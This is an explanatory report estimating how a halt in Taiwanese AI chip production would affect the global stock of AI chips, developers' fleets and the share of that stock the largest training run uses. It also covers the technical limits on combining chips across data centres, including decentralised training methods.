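# The largest AI training run and the global stock of AI chips after a chip supply shock

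## Chip production, installed chips and training runs

Developers train and run modern AI models on AI chips (also called AI accelerators), which are processors built for that work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all the advanced ones. A war, blockade or earthquake there could stop most of the world's production at once, so anyone forecasting when AI will reach a given level of ability has to estimate how much such a stoppage would delay it.

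After a chip supply shock, a developer or government could keep enlarging its training runs for a while by claiming more of the chips already in data centres. Those chips would go on working, and the largest known training run used only roughly 1% of them. The shock might therefore delay AI development by less time than it delays chip production.

### From the factory to the training run

Four quantities are easy to confuse. *Chip supply* is the new AI computing capacity that manufacturers produce and deliver in a given period. The *global stock* is every AI chip installed and working at a given moment. A developer's *fleet* is the part of that stock it can use, owned or rented, for research, training and serving users. The *largest run* is the training run that has used the most arithmetic operations (FLOP) up to a given date.

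AI chips differ in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e). A chip's value in H100e is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. These are theoretical peak speeds, and real performance can differ.

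Chip supply in 2025 came to more than 10 million H100e, which brought total sales to about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes behind the database. The working stock was smaller because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates it at about 16 million at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet was then about 1.7 million H100e, nearly all of it rented from cloud companies. The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used roughly 5×10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

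Deliveries add to the global stock of chips, purchases and rental contracts divide that stock into fleets, and a developer sets aside part of its fleet for weeks or months for one training run. People can change who uses existing chips, and for what, without producing new ones. The growth rates already differ. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, while OpenAI's fleet grew about 4× in 2025 and the global stock about 3×. Training compute can grow faster than the stock only if runs last longer, use their chips more efficiently or take a larger share of them.

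### What a halt in deliveries does

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips triples every year, and grows from 100 in January to 300 by the end of December. Two thirds of the chips at the end of the year arrived during that year. If every factory then closes, the 300 chips remain, so nobody immediately loses computing power. But after one year the world has 300 chips instead of 900, and after two years it has 300 instead of 2,700.

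Actual growth is close to this example, perhaps a little slower. The stock tripled in 2025, but Epoch AI also finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a 2.6× rise in computing capacity over a year. If the stock grows 2.5× a year, the last twelve months' deliveries make up 60% of it, and a one-year halt leaves the world with 40% of the chips it would otherwise have had.

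If chip production stopped, the stock of working chips would still grow at first, as companies installed chips they had already bought. At the end of 2025, between 4 and 8 million H100e had been sold but were not yet in use. Installing them all would have raised the working stock by a quarter on the low figure and by two thirds on the high one. The low figure seems the likelier estimate of the chips actually awaiting installation, since CoreWeave, a cloud company, cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. There is probably no large reserve beyond this backlog. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive attributed the industry's shortage to chips, not power.

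Reopening the factories would not restore the old growth rate. In the example, deliveries at the previous year's volume of 200 would increase the stock from 300 to 500, or by two thirds, whereas the stock had been tripling before the shock. To triple the stock again, manufacturers would need more capacity than they had before the shock.

### Where advanced chips come from

Nvidia and Google design their AI chips but leave fabrication, the printing of circuits on silicon wafers, to a foundry. A foundry manufactures other companies' designs in plants called fabs. Nvidia and Google nearly always use the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC handles almost all leading-edge fabrication and also the packaging that joins the finished parts, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Two of the three main makers of memory for AI chips, SK Hynix and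 Samsung, are in South Korea.

Lower estimates of Taiwan's share of chip production usually cover more than AI chips. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, say TSMC accounts for nearly 90% of production at the most advanced nodes (generations of manufacturing process). An analyst cited in the Tom's Hardware article *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* puts Taiwan at 22% of the world's capacity for chips of every kind, behind South Korea's 28%. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore cut off nearly all AI chips while leaving three quarters of the world's total chip capacity unaffected.

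TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in 2025, at the 4-nanometre node. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) note in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that these chips still have to go to Taiwan for packaging before American customers can use them, and they expect no meaningful American independence from Taiwan before 2030. According to Culpium's *A $65 Billion Unprofitable Monopoly*, more Arizona fabs are scheduled to scale up in 2028 and 2030. Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* reports that TSMC's planned American investment has grown to as much as $250 billion, including packaging plants.

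Samsung and Intel are the other candidates. Culpium treats Intel as a possible serious competitor if its coming processes, 18A and 14A, work well, which is a large if. China has its own designers and fabs, and a war might disturb them less, but their output is small in H100e terms. Cambricon, one of the Chinese designers, sold about 110,000 of its Siyuan 590 chips in 2025. At about a quarter of an H100 each, that is some 29,000 H100e in a year when world sales passed 10 million. (Huawei sells more.)

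Powers-Riggs and Bresnick infer from the construction schedule that if China's leaders wanted to slow American AI by cutting off Taiwan, they would gain most by doing it before the overseas plants can operate independently. They add that politics would still matter more than chips in any such decision.

### The closed Strait of Hormuz

In 2026 the industry faced a milder threat, which strained the fabs' supplies but did not damage the fabs themselves. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. This held back about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas. Qatar is also a large helium producer, so the stoppage held back much of the Persian Gulf's helium, which makes up a third of the world's supply. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan and South Korea get 30–40% of their electricity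 from gas, and fabs use helium to cool wafers.

Epoch AI nevertheless rated the risk to Asian fabs as low, because chipmakers can afford to outbid almost anyone. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At average industrial prices, that cost about $3 billion, under 3% of its revenue. Because TSMC's operating margin is above 50%, power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. The same reasoning applies to helium, though with less confidence.

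The analysis also separates existing data centres from planned ones. Electricity for an H100 costs roughly $1,000 a year at American prices, while the chip rents for more than $15,000, so an operator who has already paid for the hardware has a strong incentive to keep it running. A developer who has not started building may drop the project if costs rise by 10–20%. An energy shock of this sort therefore slows additions to the stock of chips but has little effect on those already installed.

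The forecast was based on quick research, was made when the ceasefire was a day old, and did not cover a dramatic escalation. Later shipments are consistent with it. Broadcom, which places Google's TPU orders with TSMC, doubled its quarterly deliveries between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. But this is weak evidence about a war over Taiwan, because rich companies can outbid other buyers for gas and helium, while leading-edge fabs have no comparable spare supply.

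### How long an outage might last

Published estimates of how long a disruption would last range from two months to fifteen years, largely because they concern different events. Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* describes the shortest, a two-month disruption of TSMC's production in a war game at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A bad accident or a brief blockade would cause a disruption of roughly that length. A wafer spends about 100 days in a modern fab, so even an earthquake that ruined every wafer in progress but spared the machines would destroy about three months' output. Rebuilding a destroyed fab has historically taken about three years.

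The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two very different estimates of what would follow the complete loss of TSMC: other firms would catch up with TSMC in 20 months, or world microprocessor production would fall to its early-2000s level for perhaps 15 years.

The 20 months covers the time rivals would need to match TSMC, but not the time needed to replace its volume. Including the steps below brings the delay to a few years. Nvidia would have to bid for production capacity at Samsung, which has contracts with other customers. Engineers would have to redesign the chips for Samsung's process, make new masks (the plates that carry the circuit patterns) and work through months of poor yields. Manufacturers would then have to build enough new fabs to fill the orders of TSMC's other customers, including Apple. This middle estimate assumes that most of Taiwan's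 output is lost and that factories elsewhere keep running.

The 15-year figure applies to the total loss of not just the fabs but also the engineers who know how to run them and the Taiwanese suppliers on which Samsung and Intel also depend. It predates TSMC's production in Arizona. It also covers chips in general, whereas buyers would pay the most to restore the supply of AI chips. For AI computing, the figure is better treated as an upper bound than as a central estimate.

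A forecaster needs to know the *outage length*, the time during which the global stock does not grow, and none of these numbers measures exactly that. Some production would survive almost any shock. If plants outside Taiwan kept up a tenth of the previous year's deliveries, the stock in the earlier example would grow by about 7% a year. Treating the stock as frozen is a fair approximation, though slightly too pessimistic.

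### How installed chips wear out

A frozen stock also assumes that the old chips keep working. Epoch AI estimates their typical lifespan at "likely between 3-6 years", which is not a measured failure rate. The database omits retirements on the grounds that they hardly matter while deliveries grow so fast. That is reasonable for counting chips today. But because of that growth, most chips would be very new when deliveries stopped, so the stock would shrink little at first and then most of it would reach the end of its life at about the same time.

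For a rough calculation, suppose that the stock tripled every year until the halt and that every chip fails exactly at the end of its life.

| Years without deliveries | Stock left, 3-year life | Stock left, 6-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | over 99% |
| 2 | 69% | 99% |
| 3 | none | 96% |
| 4 | none | 89% |
| 5 | none | 67% |

Real chips would fail more gradually than this. Owners would probably also keep them longer, since they usually retire a chip partly because a better one is for sale, and none would be during an outage. However, a shortage of spare parts might shorten chips' lives. Over a 20-month outage, wear would reduce the stock slightly if chips last six years and noticeably if they last three. Over an outage of five years or more, the "frozen" stock would shrink, and wear could matter as much as the missing deliveries.

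### Which quantity to reduce

The essay on Taiwan war timelines criticizes AI forecasters for seldom saying how a conflict would change their predicted dates, or even that they have left the possibility out. When the essay was written, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at around 22% by the end of 2027, which the author thought a bit high, and 37% before 2030.

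To include the shock in a *timeline model*, which forecasts quantitatively when AI will reach a stated capability, the modeller must choose which quantity to reduce and for how long. Holding the global stock of chips flat for the length of the outage is close to what would physically happen. Holding the largest training run flat as well assumes that no one can assemble a bigger share of existing chips for a single run. Holding a developer's whole fleet flat assumes that the developer cannot buy, rent or commandeer chips that others now use.

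## How much of the world's AI compute the largest run uses

How much this choice matters depends on how close the largest run and the biggest fleets already are to using all the world's chips. The *run share* is the fraction of the global stock that the largest run occupies while it lasts. The *fleet share* is the fraction of the global stock in one developer's fleet. The run share equals the developer's fleet share multiplied by the fraction of its fleet that it puts into the run. If a developer has 10% of the world's chips and puts half of them into the largest run, its fleet share is 10% and the run share is 5%.

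In a shortage, a developer could put more of its fleet into a run by cutting back its other work, but it could raise its fleet's share of the world's AI compute only by getting chips that someone else was using.

Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 2% of the AI chip stock that existed when xAI trained it. The 1% figure compares the run with the larger stock working at the end of 2025, when OpenAI's fleet made up 11–15% of the total.

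### Counting the world's chips

Epoch AI infers most chip sales from revenue. Nvidia reports its AI computing revenue each quarter. Epoch splits this among Nvidia's chip models, using the company's comments to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price per chip. For Google's TPUs, Epoch starts from Broadcom's revenue, and for Huawei's chips, it combines analysts' estimates.

These estimates add up to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. By coincidence, the number of physical chips was also roughly 20 million, according to Epoch AI.

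Epoch AI's estimates for individual chip types are uncertain, with most 90% intervals spanning a factor of about two. But the estimates for Nvidia, whose chips make up about two thirds of the total, can be checked against figures from its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. The revenue model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, the model's total was around 7% below Huang's.

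Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists two large corrections from early 2026. One raised the estimated computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%. The other cut the estimated number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed a figure. Each changed the estimated world total by roughly a million H100e or less.

Installation time is a bigger source of error. It accounts for the gap between the estimates of 16 million and 12 million working H100e, and nobody has published good data on the delay. The stock has also grown since. At Epoch AI's latest growth rate of 2.6× in a year, 16 million working H100e would grow to about 42 million by the end of 2026, but this is an extrapolation and the rate may not apply exactly to those twelve months.

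### The five largest known fleets

OpenAI's fleet is the best documented because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from this power. It assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia's chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, and divides the power by what a server of each model draws. This gives 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million.

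The agreement is reassuring, although both methods have wide intervals. If OpenAI's figure included cooling and other building loads as well as computing equipment, the power method would be badly wrong and the fleet would be just over 1 million H100e. The model assigns this a 10% probability.

The evidence on the other developers is weaker. For Anthropic, it is mainly a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap.

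For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the researchers start with the compute the parent company owns and estimate the AI lab's share at around half in both cases. They call the Meta split "pretty rough". Compute is easier to estimate for SpaceXAI, xAI's name since SpaceX bought it, because nearly all of its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee.

The table gives the median estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2026, with shares calculated from both figures for the working stock.

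| Developer | Fleet at the end of 2025, million H100e (90% interval) | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 5% |
| Sum of the five medians | 6.13 | 38% | 51% |

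In May, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI accounted for 10–15% of the working stock, OpenAI and Anthropic together for 15–20%, and all five developers for probably under half. Using the September medians, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 18–24%. The five developers' share is still under half, unless installation took as long as two quarters.

These fleets exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Including them could increase OpenAI's fleet by up to a quarter, but OpenAI probably could not have reassigned them to a training run. The chips outside the five fleets probably do many jobs, such as choosing adverts and videos for social networks, running open-weight models and serving smaller AI companies. Cloud companies and other large technology firms own most of them.

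### From FLOP to chips

Converting Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP into a number of chips requires the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the run achieved and the length of the run.

An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. It is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, the older standard for training, which gives roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. No run sustains the peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose the run achieves 40% of the peak, a common assumption for the *utilisation* of a large run, and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. One H100e then contributes:

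10^15 × 0.40 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 3.5×10^21 FLOP

Dividing 5×10^26 by this gives about 145,000 H100e, or 0.9% of a working stock of 16 million.

xAI has not confirmed the 100 days or the 40%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chips needed (H100e) | Run share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145,000 | 0.9% |
| Run lasts 60 days | 241,000 | 1.5% |
| Run lasts 180 days | 80,000 | 0.5% |
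| Utilisation of 30% | 193,000 | 1.2% |
| Utilisation of 50% | 116,000 | 0.7% |
| 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 72,000 | 0.5% |
| Working stock of 12 million | 145,000 | 1.2% |
| Working stock of 6.7 million (end of March 2025) | 145,000 | 2.2% |

Training with 8-bit numbers is now common among leading developers, so the 16-bit baseline may overstate how many chips a recent run needs. The reduction is usually less than half, because some steps still need more precise numbers.

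Varying the assumptions together widens the range. A 180-day run at 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic would need 32,000 H100e, or 0.2% of 16 million. A 60-day run at 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would need 321,000, or 2%. The estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP is also uncertain. If the true figure were twice as large, every share in the table would double.

The size of xAI's fleet rules out the top of that range. By about February 2025, the company had 200,000 Hopper chips at Colossus 1, its first Memphis site, and perhaps another 34,000 H100e elsewhere. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the whole fleet would have needed about 62 days to perform 5×10^26 FLOP. A shorter run would have required better utilisation or 8-bit arithmetic. On the baseline assumptions, Grok 4 used about 60% of xAI's fleet.

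### The date of the stock

The last row of the table makes the largest difference. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so it trained the model when the world had far fewer chips than in December. Cumulative sales tripled during 2025, so they were about 6.7 million H100e at the start of the year. If installation takes one quarter, that was the working stock at the end of March. xAI's fleet was then about 3.5% of the global stock, and Grok 4's run share was about 2%.

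The true shares may have been somewhat higher. Overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 servers in early 2025, so an unusually large part of what Nvidia had sold was not yet running. But a developer cannot train on more chips than it has, so the run's share could not have exceeded xAI's fleet share, which was under 5% even if installation took two quarters.

The familiar 1% figure therefore compares a training run from the first half of 2025 with the stock of chips at the end of that year. It is correct as the share of the chips working in December that another Grok 4 would have needed, but it understates the share of the world's computing capacity that a leading developer was willing and able to put into one run. A forecaster estimating how much a run could still grow after a shock should use a run and a stock from the same date.

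### Runs with known chip counts

The number of chips is public for a few runs, so no conversion is necessary. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, and xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 the same year. The quarterly sales that Epoch AI lists add up to about 2.5 million H100 equivalents by the end of March 2024, which approximates the working stock in mid-2024. Llama 3 405B used 0.6% of that stock and Grok 2 used 0.8%.

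Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025 was for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released. The run used 32,000 H100s, or about 0.5% of the global stock at the end of March 2025. Meta's AI lab and xAI had fleets of similar size at the end of 2024, an estimated 248,000 and 203,000 H100e, although the Meta figure is very uncertain. Behemoth used about 13% of the lab's fleet, while Grok 4 used more than half of xAI's. Grok 4 therefore used a larger share of the global stock mostly because xAI committed a larger share of its fleet.

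At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have matched the Grok 4 training run with 8% of its fleet. If it had committed 60%, as xAI apparently did, the run would have used about a million H100e, or 6–7% of the global stock. OpenAI probably didn't come close to 60%, since about half of its computing capacity served users and most of its research compute has historically gone to experiments. Still, a single developer could have raised the largest run's share of the global stock severalfold without more chips.

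### Runs have grown faster than the stock

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the 5× annual growth in training compute is 4× to 6×. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a slightly lower rate of 4.1× a year since 2010 for the most notable AI models of all kinds.

The stock has grown more slowly. Epoch AI found that the stock of Nvidia chips alone has grown 2.3× a year since 2019. For all the large chip designers together, the rate has been about 3.3× a year since 2022, and it was about 3× in 2025. The rate may be falling, and if deliveries keep growing at their recent 2.5× a year, it will settle towards 2.5×. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown in deliveries, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

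If the compute used by the largest run grows 5× a year and the world's stock of AI compute grows 3×, the run's share of the stock rises by two thirds each year and increases tenfold in about four and a half years, even without a supply shock. With runs growing 4× and the stock 3×, a tenfold increase takes eight years. With runs growing 6× and the stock 2.5×, it takes a little over two and a half. These figures assume that run length, utilisation and precision stay the same. Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs and more efficient use of chips, so the largest run's share has probably risen more slowly than the growth rates suggest.

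OpenAI's share of the working stock has risen too. Its fleet grew from about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Assuming chips take one quarter to install, the working stock at the end of 2024 was about 5 million H100e, and OpenAI's share rose from roughly 8% to 11% over the following year. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the previous year's amount, and newer chips do more work per dollar. If its fleet grew 3–4× in 2026 while the working stock reached 42 million H100e, its share at the end of that year would be 12–17%.

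### The missing runs of 2026

Grok 4's training run is still the largest with a public compute estimate, more than a year after the model's release. Newer models are much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were the top two models on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in September 2026, but neither company has disclosed how much compute it used for training. There has been little public data on closed models since early 2025, so the largest known run may be much smaller than the largest actual one.

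However, a more capable model does not necessarily come from a larger run. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 was a very large model that learned mostly by predicting text. For GPT-5, OpenAI seems to have gained more improvement per unit of compute by training a smaller model further on reasoning problems. A change like this can interrupt the growth of the largest run for a year or more while models continue to improve. The 5× growth rate since 2020 might therefore have slowed after early 2025 without the available data showing it.

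If no training run had exceeded Grok 4's by the end of 2026, the largest run would need only about 0.35% of a global stock of 42 million H100 equivalents (H100e). If runs had instead kept growing 5× a year from the middle of 2025, the largest would use about 5.6×10^27 FLOP. On the baseline assumptions, that would require 1.6 million H100e, or nearly 4% of the stock. A run of that size is feasible, since it would take about a quarter of OpenAI's fleet if the fleet had quadrupled during the year.

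## How many existing chips one training run could combine

Distance, breakdowns and differences between chips limit how many chips a developer can combine to train one model, even if it has access to more. These limits set the technical *share ceiling*, the highest run share that the technology allows. The table shows what three pools of chips could have supplied at the end of 2025, on the same assumptions as for Grok 4 (100 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic).

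| Pool of chips, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of 16 million | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single site | 0.47 million | 3% | 1.6×10^27 | 3 |
| OpenAI's whole fleet | 1.74 million | 11% | 6.0×10^27 | 12 |
| A quarter of the working stock | 4 million | 25% | 1.4×10^28 | 28 |

### One site

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete about 70 GPT-4-scale runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. At roughly 2.1×10^25 FLOP each, these runs would total 1.5×10^27 FLOP, three times the compute used to train Grok 4. A single run of that size would be harder than 70 separate runs, because separate runs don't need to exchange data with each other.

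The largest site is now four times bigger. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, at 1.475 million H100e. In 100 days it could perform about 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. But it holds only about 3.5% of the 42 million H100e that the world may have by the end of 2026, only slightly more than the largest site's share a year earlier. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has grown 3.3× a year, not much faster than the global stock, and expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After a chip supply shock, the larger sites planned to follow it might have only some of their chips.

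One run might not be able to use the whole site. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software, also use Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

Engineers divide a run among the chips at a site in several ways at once. With *data parallelism*, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and process different text. With *pipeline parallelism*, each group holds some of the model's layers and passes its output to the next group. With *tensor parallelism*, chips split individual matrix multiplications and must exchange results after every one or two multiplications, so developers use it only over the fastest links, between neighbouring chips.

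As a training run uses more chips, each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that three-month runs become inefficient above about 2×10^28 FLOP with present technology, because moving data takes longer than calculating. All three pools in the table fall below that threshold, but a quarter of the stock expected at the end of 2026 could supply 3.6×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, which is above it.

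The threshold depends on the *batch size*, the amount of text a model processes between updates. With larger batches, the chips do more work between exchanges of data. But past a *critical batch size*, extra text does little to improve each update. If the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data as fast as one 2024 experiment found, training stays efficient up to about 3×10^30 FLOP.

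At much larger scales, adding chips stops helping altogether. A model has to make its updates one after another, and each takes a minimum time for signals to travel between chips. Suppose a model has N parameters and L layers, and trains on 20N *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in batches of B. It makes 20N/B updates, each with at least four exchanges per layer. If an exchange takes time t, a run of length T is possible only if:

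4 × L × t ≤ T × B / (20N)

If a model has 120 layers, each exchange takes 9 microseconds, batches contain 4 million tokens and training lasts three months, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and needs 2×10^31 FLOP. This "latency wall" is more than a thousand times the compute that the largest pool in the table could supply.

Broken chips are a more immediate problem. In an ordinary run all the chips work in lockstep, so one failure can stop the rest. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues at Google simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year, a deliberately harsh rate (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). Colossus 2 has perhaps 600,000 physical chips, counting each Blackwell as about 2.5 H100e. At that rate, one of them would fail every 53 seconds on average.

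If every failure stopped the run, the cluster would do useful work only 38% of the time. Dropping the affected group of chips and continuing raises this to 69%. Splitting the cluster into eight groups that train independently, and combining their results in the background, raises it to 94%. With 1.2 million chips, dropping the affected group gives 58% and splitting the cluster gives 88%. These results are simulated, and the team's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

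### One developer's whole fleet

To use its whole fleet in one training run, a developer would have to train across sites that may be hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet was nearly five times the size of Fairwater Atlanta, the largest site Epoch AI lists for it, which it shared with Microsoft. Google's largest listed site had about 210,000 H100e, equal to 13% of Google DeepMind's fleet.

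Training runs may outgrow single data centers even without a supply shock. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run would use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years if the trend continued. The Colossus 2 data center should reach only 1.8 million in early 2027.

Data parallelism is the simplest way to join sites because the sites need to communicate only once per update. Google used it to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 km apart.

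Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out the requirements for a much larger, 10-gigawatt run. Its hypothetical network is a ring of new data centres beside 23 underused gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fibre. The sites would house 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs, or about 9 million H100e, which is more than half the world's working stock at the end of 2025. At 30% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, they would perform 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

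The researchers assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for any one token, and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data. They extrapolated a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments. At that batch size, the run would make about 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. The sites would have to complete each exchange in about 250 milliseconds to lengthen the run by no more than 5%.

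A signal takes 24 milliseconds to go round the ring. Sending 16 bits for every parameter adds about 190 milliseconds if each link carries 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second, which is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. At that speed, the exchange just fits in the time available. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the servers.

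The batch size is the weakest of these assumptions. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, the 10-gigawatt run would need an update every 0.27 seconds, and exchanging data between sites would lengthen the run by about 80% unless the sites could calculate and communicate at the same time.

Smaller pools of chips need less bandwidth. If the model and batch size are scaled down by the same rules, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would need links of roughly 1 petabit a second, and a quarter of the world's stock would need about 2 petabits a second. But a developer responding to a shock would have to use its existing sites, which may have only ordinary connections between them, and laying fibre across state lines requires many permits. The 10-gigawatt design also needs more than 5,000 high-end switches, whose own chips might be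 scarce. Companies that have already connected their sites would have an advantage. Microsoft is planning a network to connect its AI data centres.

In a 2024 study of whether training could keep scaling until 2030, Epoch AI also found that networks were unlikely to be the main limit. It considered an 11,000 km fibre loop around the United States, where distance alone adds 110 milliseconds to each exchange. A 300-day run could still make 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens, that would allow about 6×10^31 FLOP.

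Bandwidth limits the size of a training run sooner than distance does. If one 2024 switch, running at 51.2 terabits a second, handled all of a site's traffic, the largest possible 300-day run would be 3×10^28 FLOP. The researchers expected links of 4 to 20 petabits a second by 2030, enough for 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 FLOP. They thought electrical power would probably limit training first, followed by chip manufacturing.

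### Synchronising less often

Sites can also manage with far slower links if they communicate less often. In 2023 Google researchers introduced a method called DiLoCo, in which every site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for many steps on different data. The sites then combine their changes. If θ_start is the shared set of parameters, θ_m is site m's version after training and there are M sites, the average change is:

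Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

A second optimiser treats Δ as an ordinary training gradient and uses it to update the shared model, which every site then adopts. The researchers found only a small loss of quality with 500 steps between exchanges. Later versions send the parameters a piece at a time while training continues. If the 23 sites in the 10-gigawatt example exchanged parameters every 500 steps and spread the traffic evenly, each link would carry about half a terabit a second instead of 6 petabits. One modern optical channel can carry that, so a developer might not need to lay new fibre.

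Copies of a model trained separately drift apart, so each unit of computing improves the model less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the reduction keeps growing at that rate, using 23 sites would cut effective compute by a factor of about 1.8. A run of 1.4×10^28 FLOP would then be equivalent to about 7.5×10^27 FLOP at a single site, fifteen times the compute used to train Grok 4.

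Douillard and colleagues found a smaller loss. The models they trained on eight groups of chips scored about as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained models at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Average scores on a few benchmarks may hide a modest loss of efficiency, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Their method also compared better with conventional training as models grew. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, describes a 12-billion-parameter run across four American regions that matched single-site training on standard benchmarks, over links of only 2–5 gigabits a second.

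The largest such model trained over ordinary internet connections is probably Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes it as broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. Its developers compressed the data exchanged during training with a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), whose comparison models include LLaMA-2, released in 2023. The run used about 1 trillion tokens and about 4×10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

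Other projects report larger losses. In *Agora* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters trained on mixed GPUs over the internet at about 63% of the efficiency of a central cluster. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three dissimilar supercomputers. Communication took only 6% of the time, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for central training. A developer who tracked only how busy the chips were would have missed this large gap.

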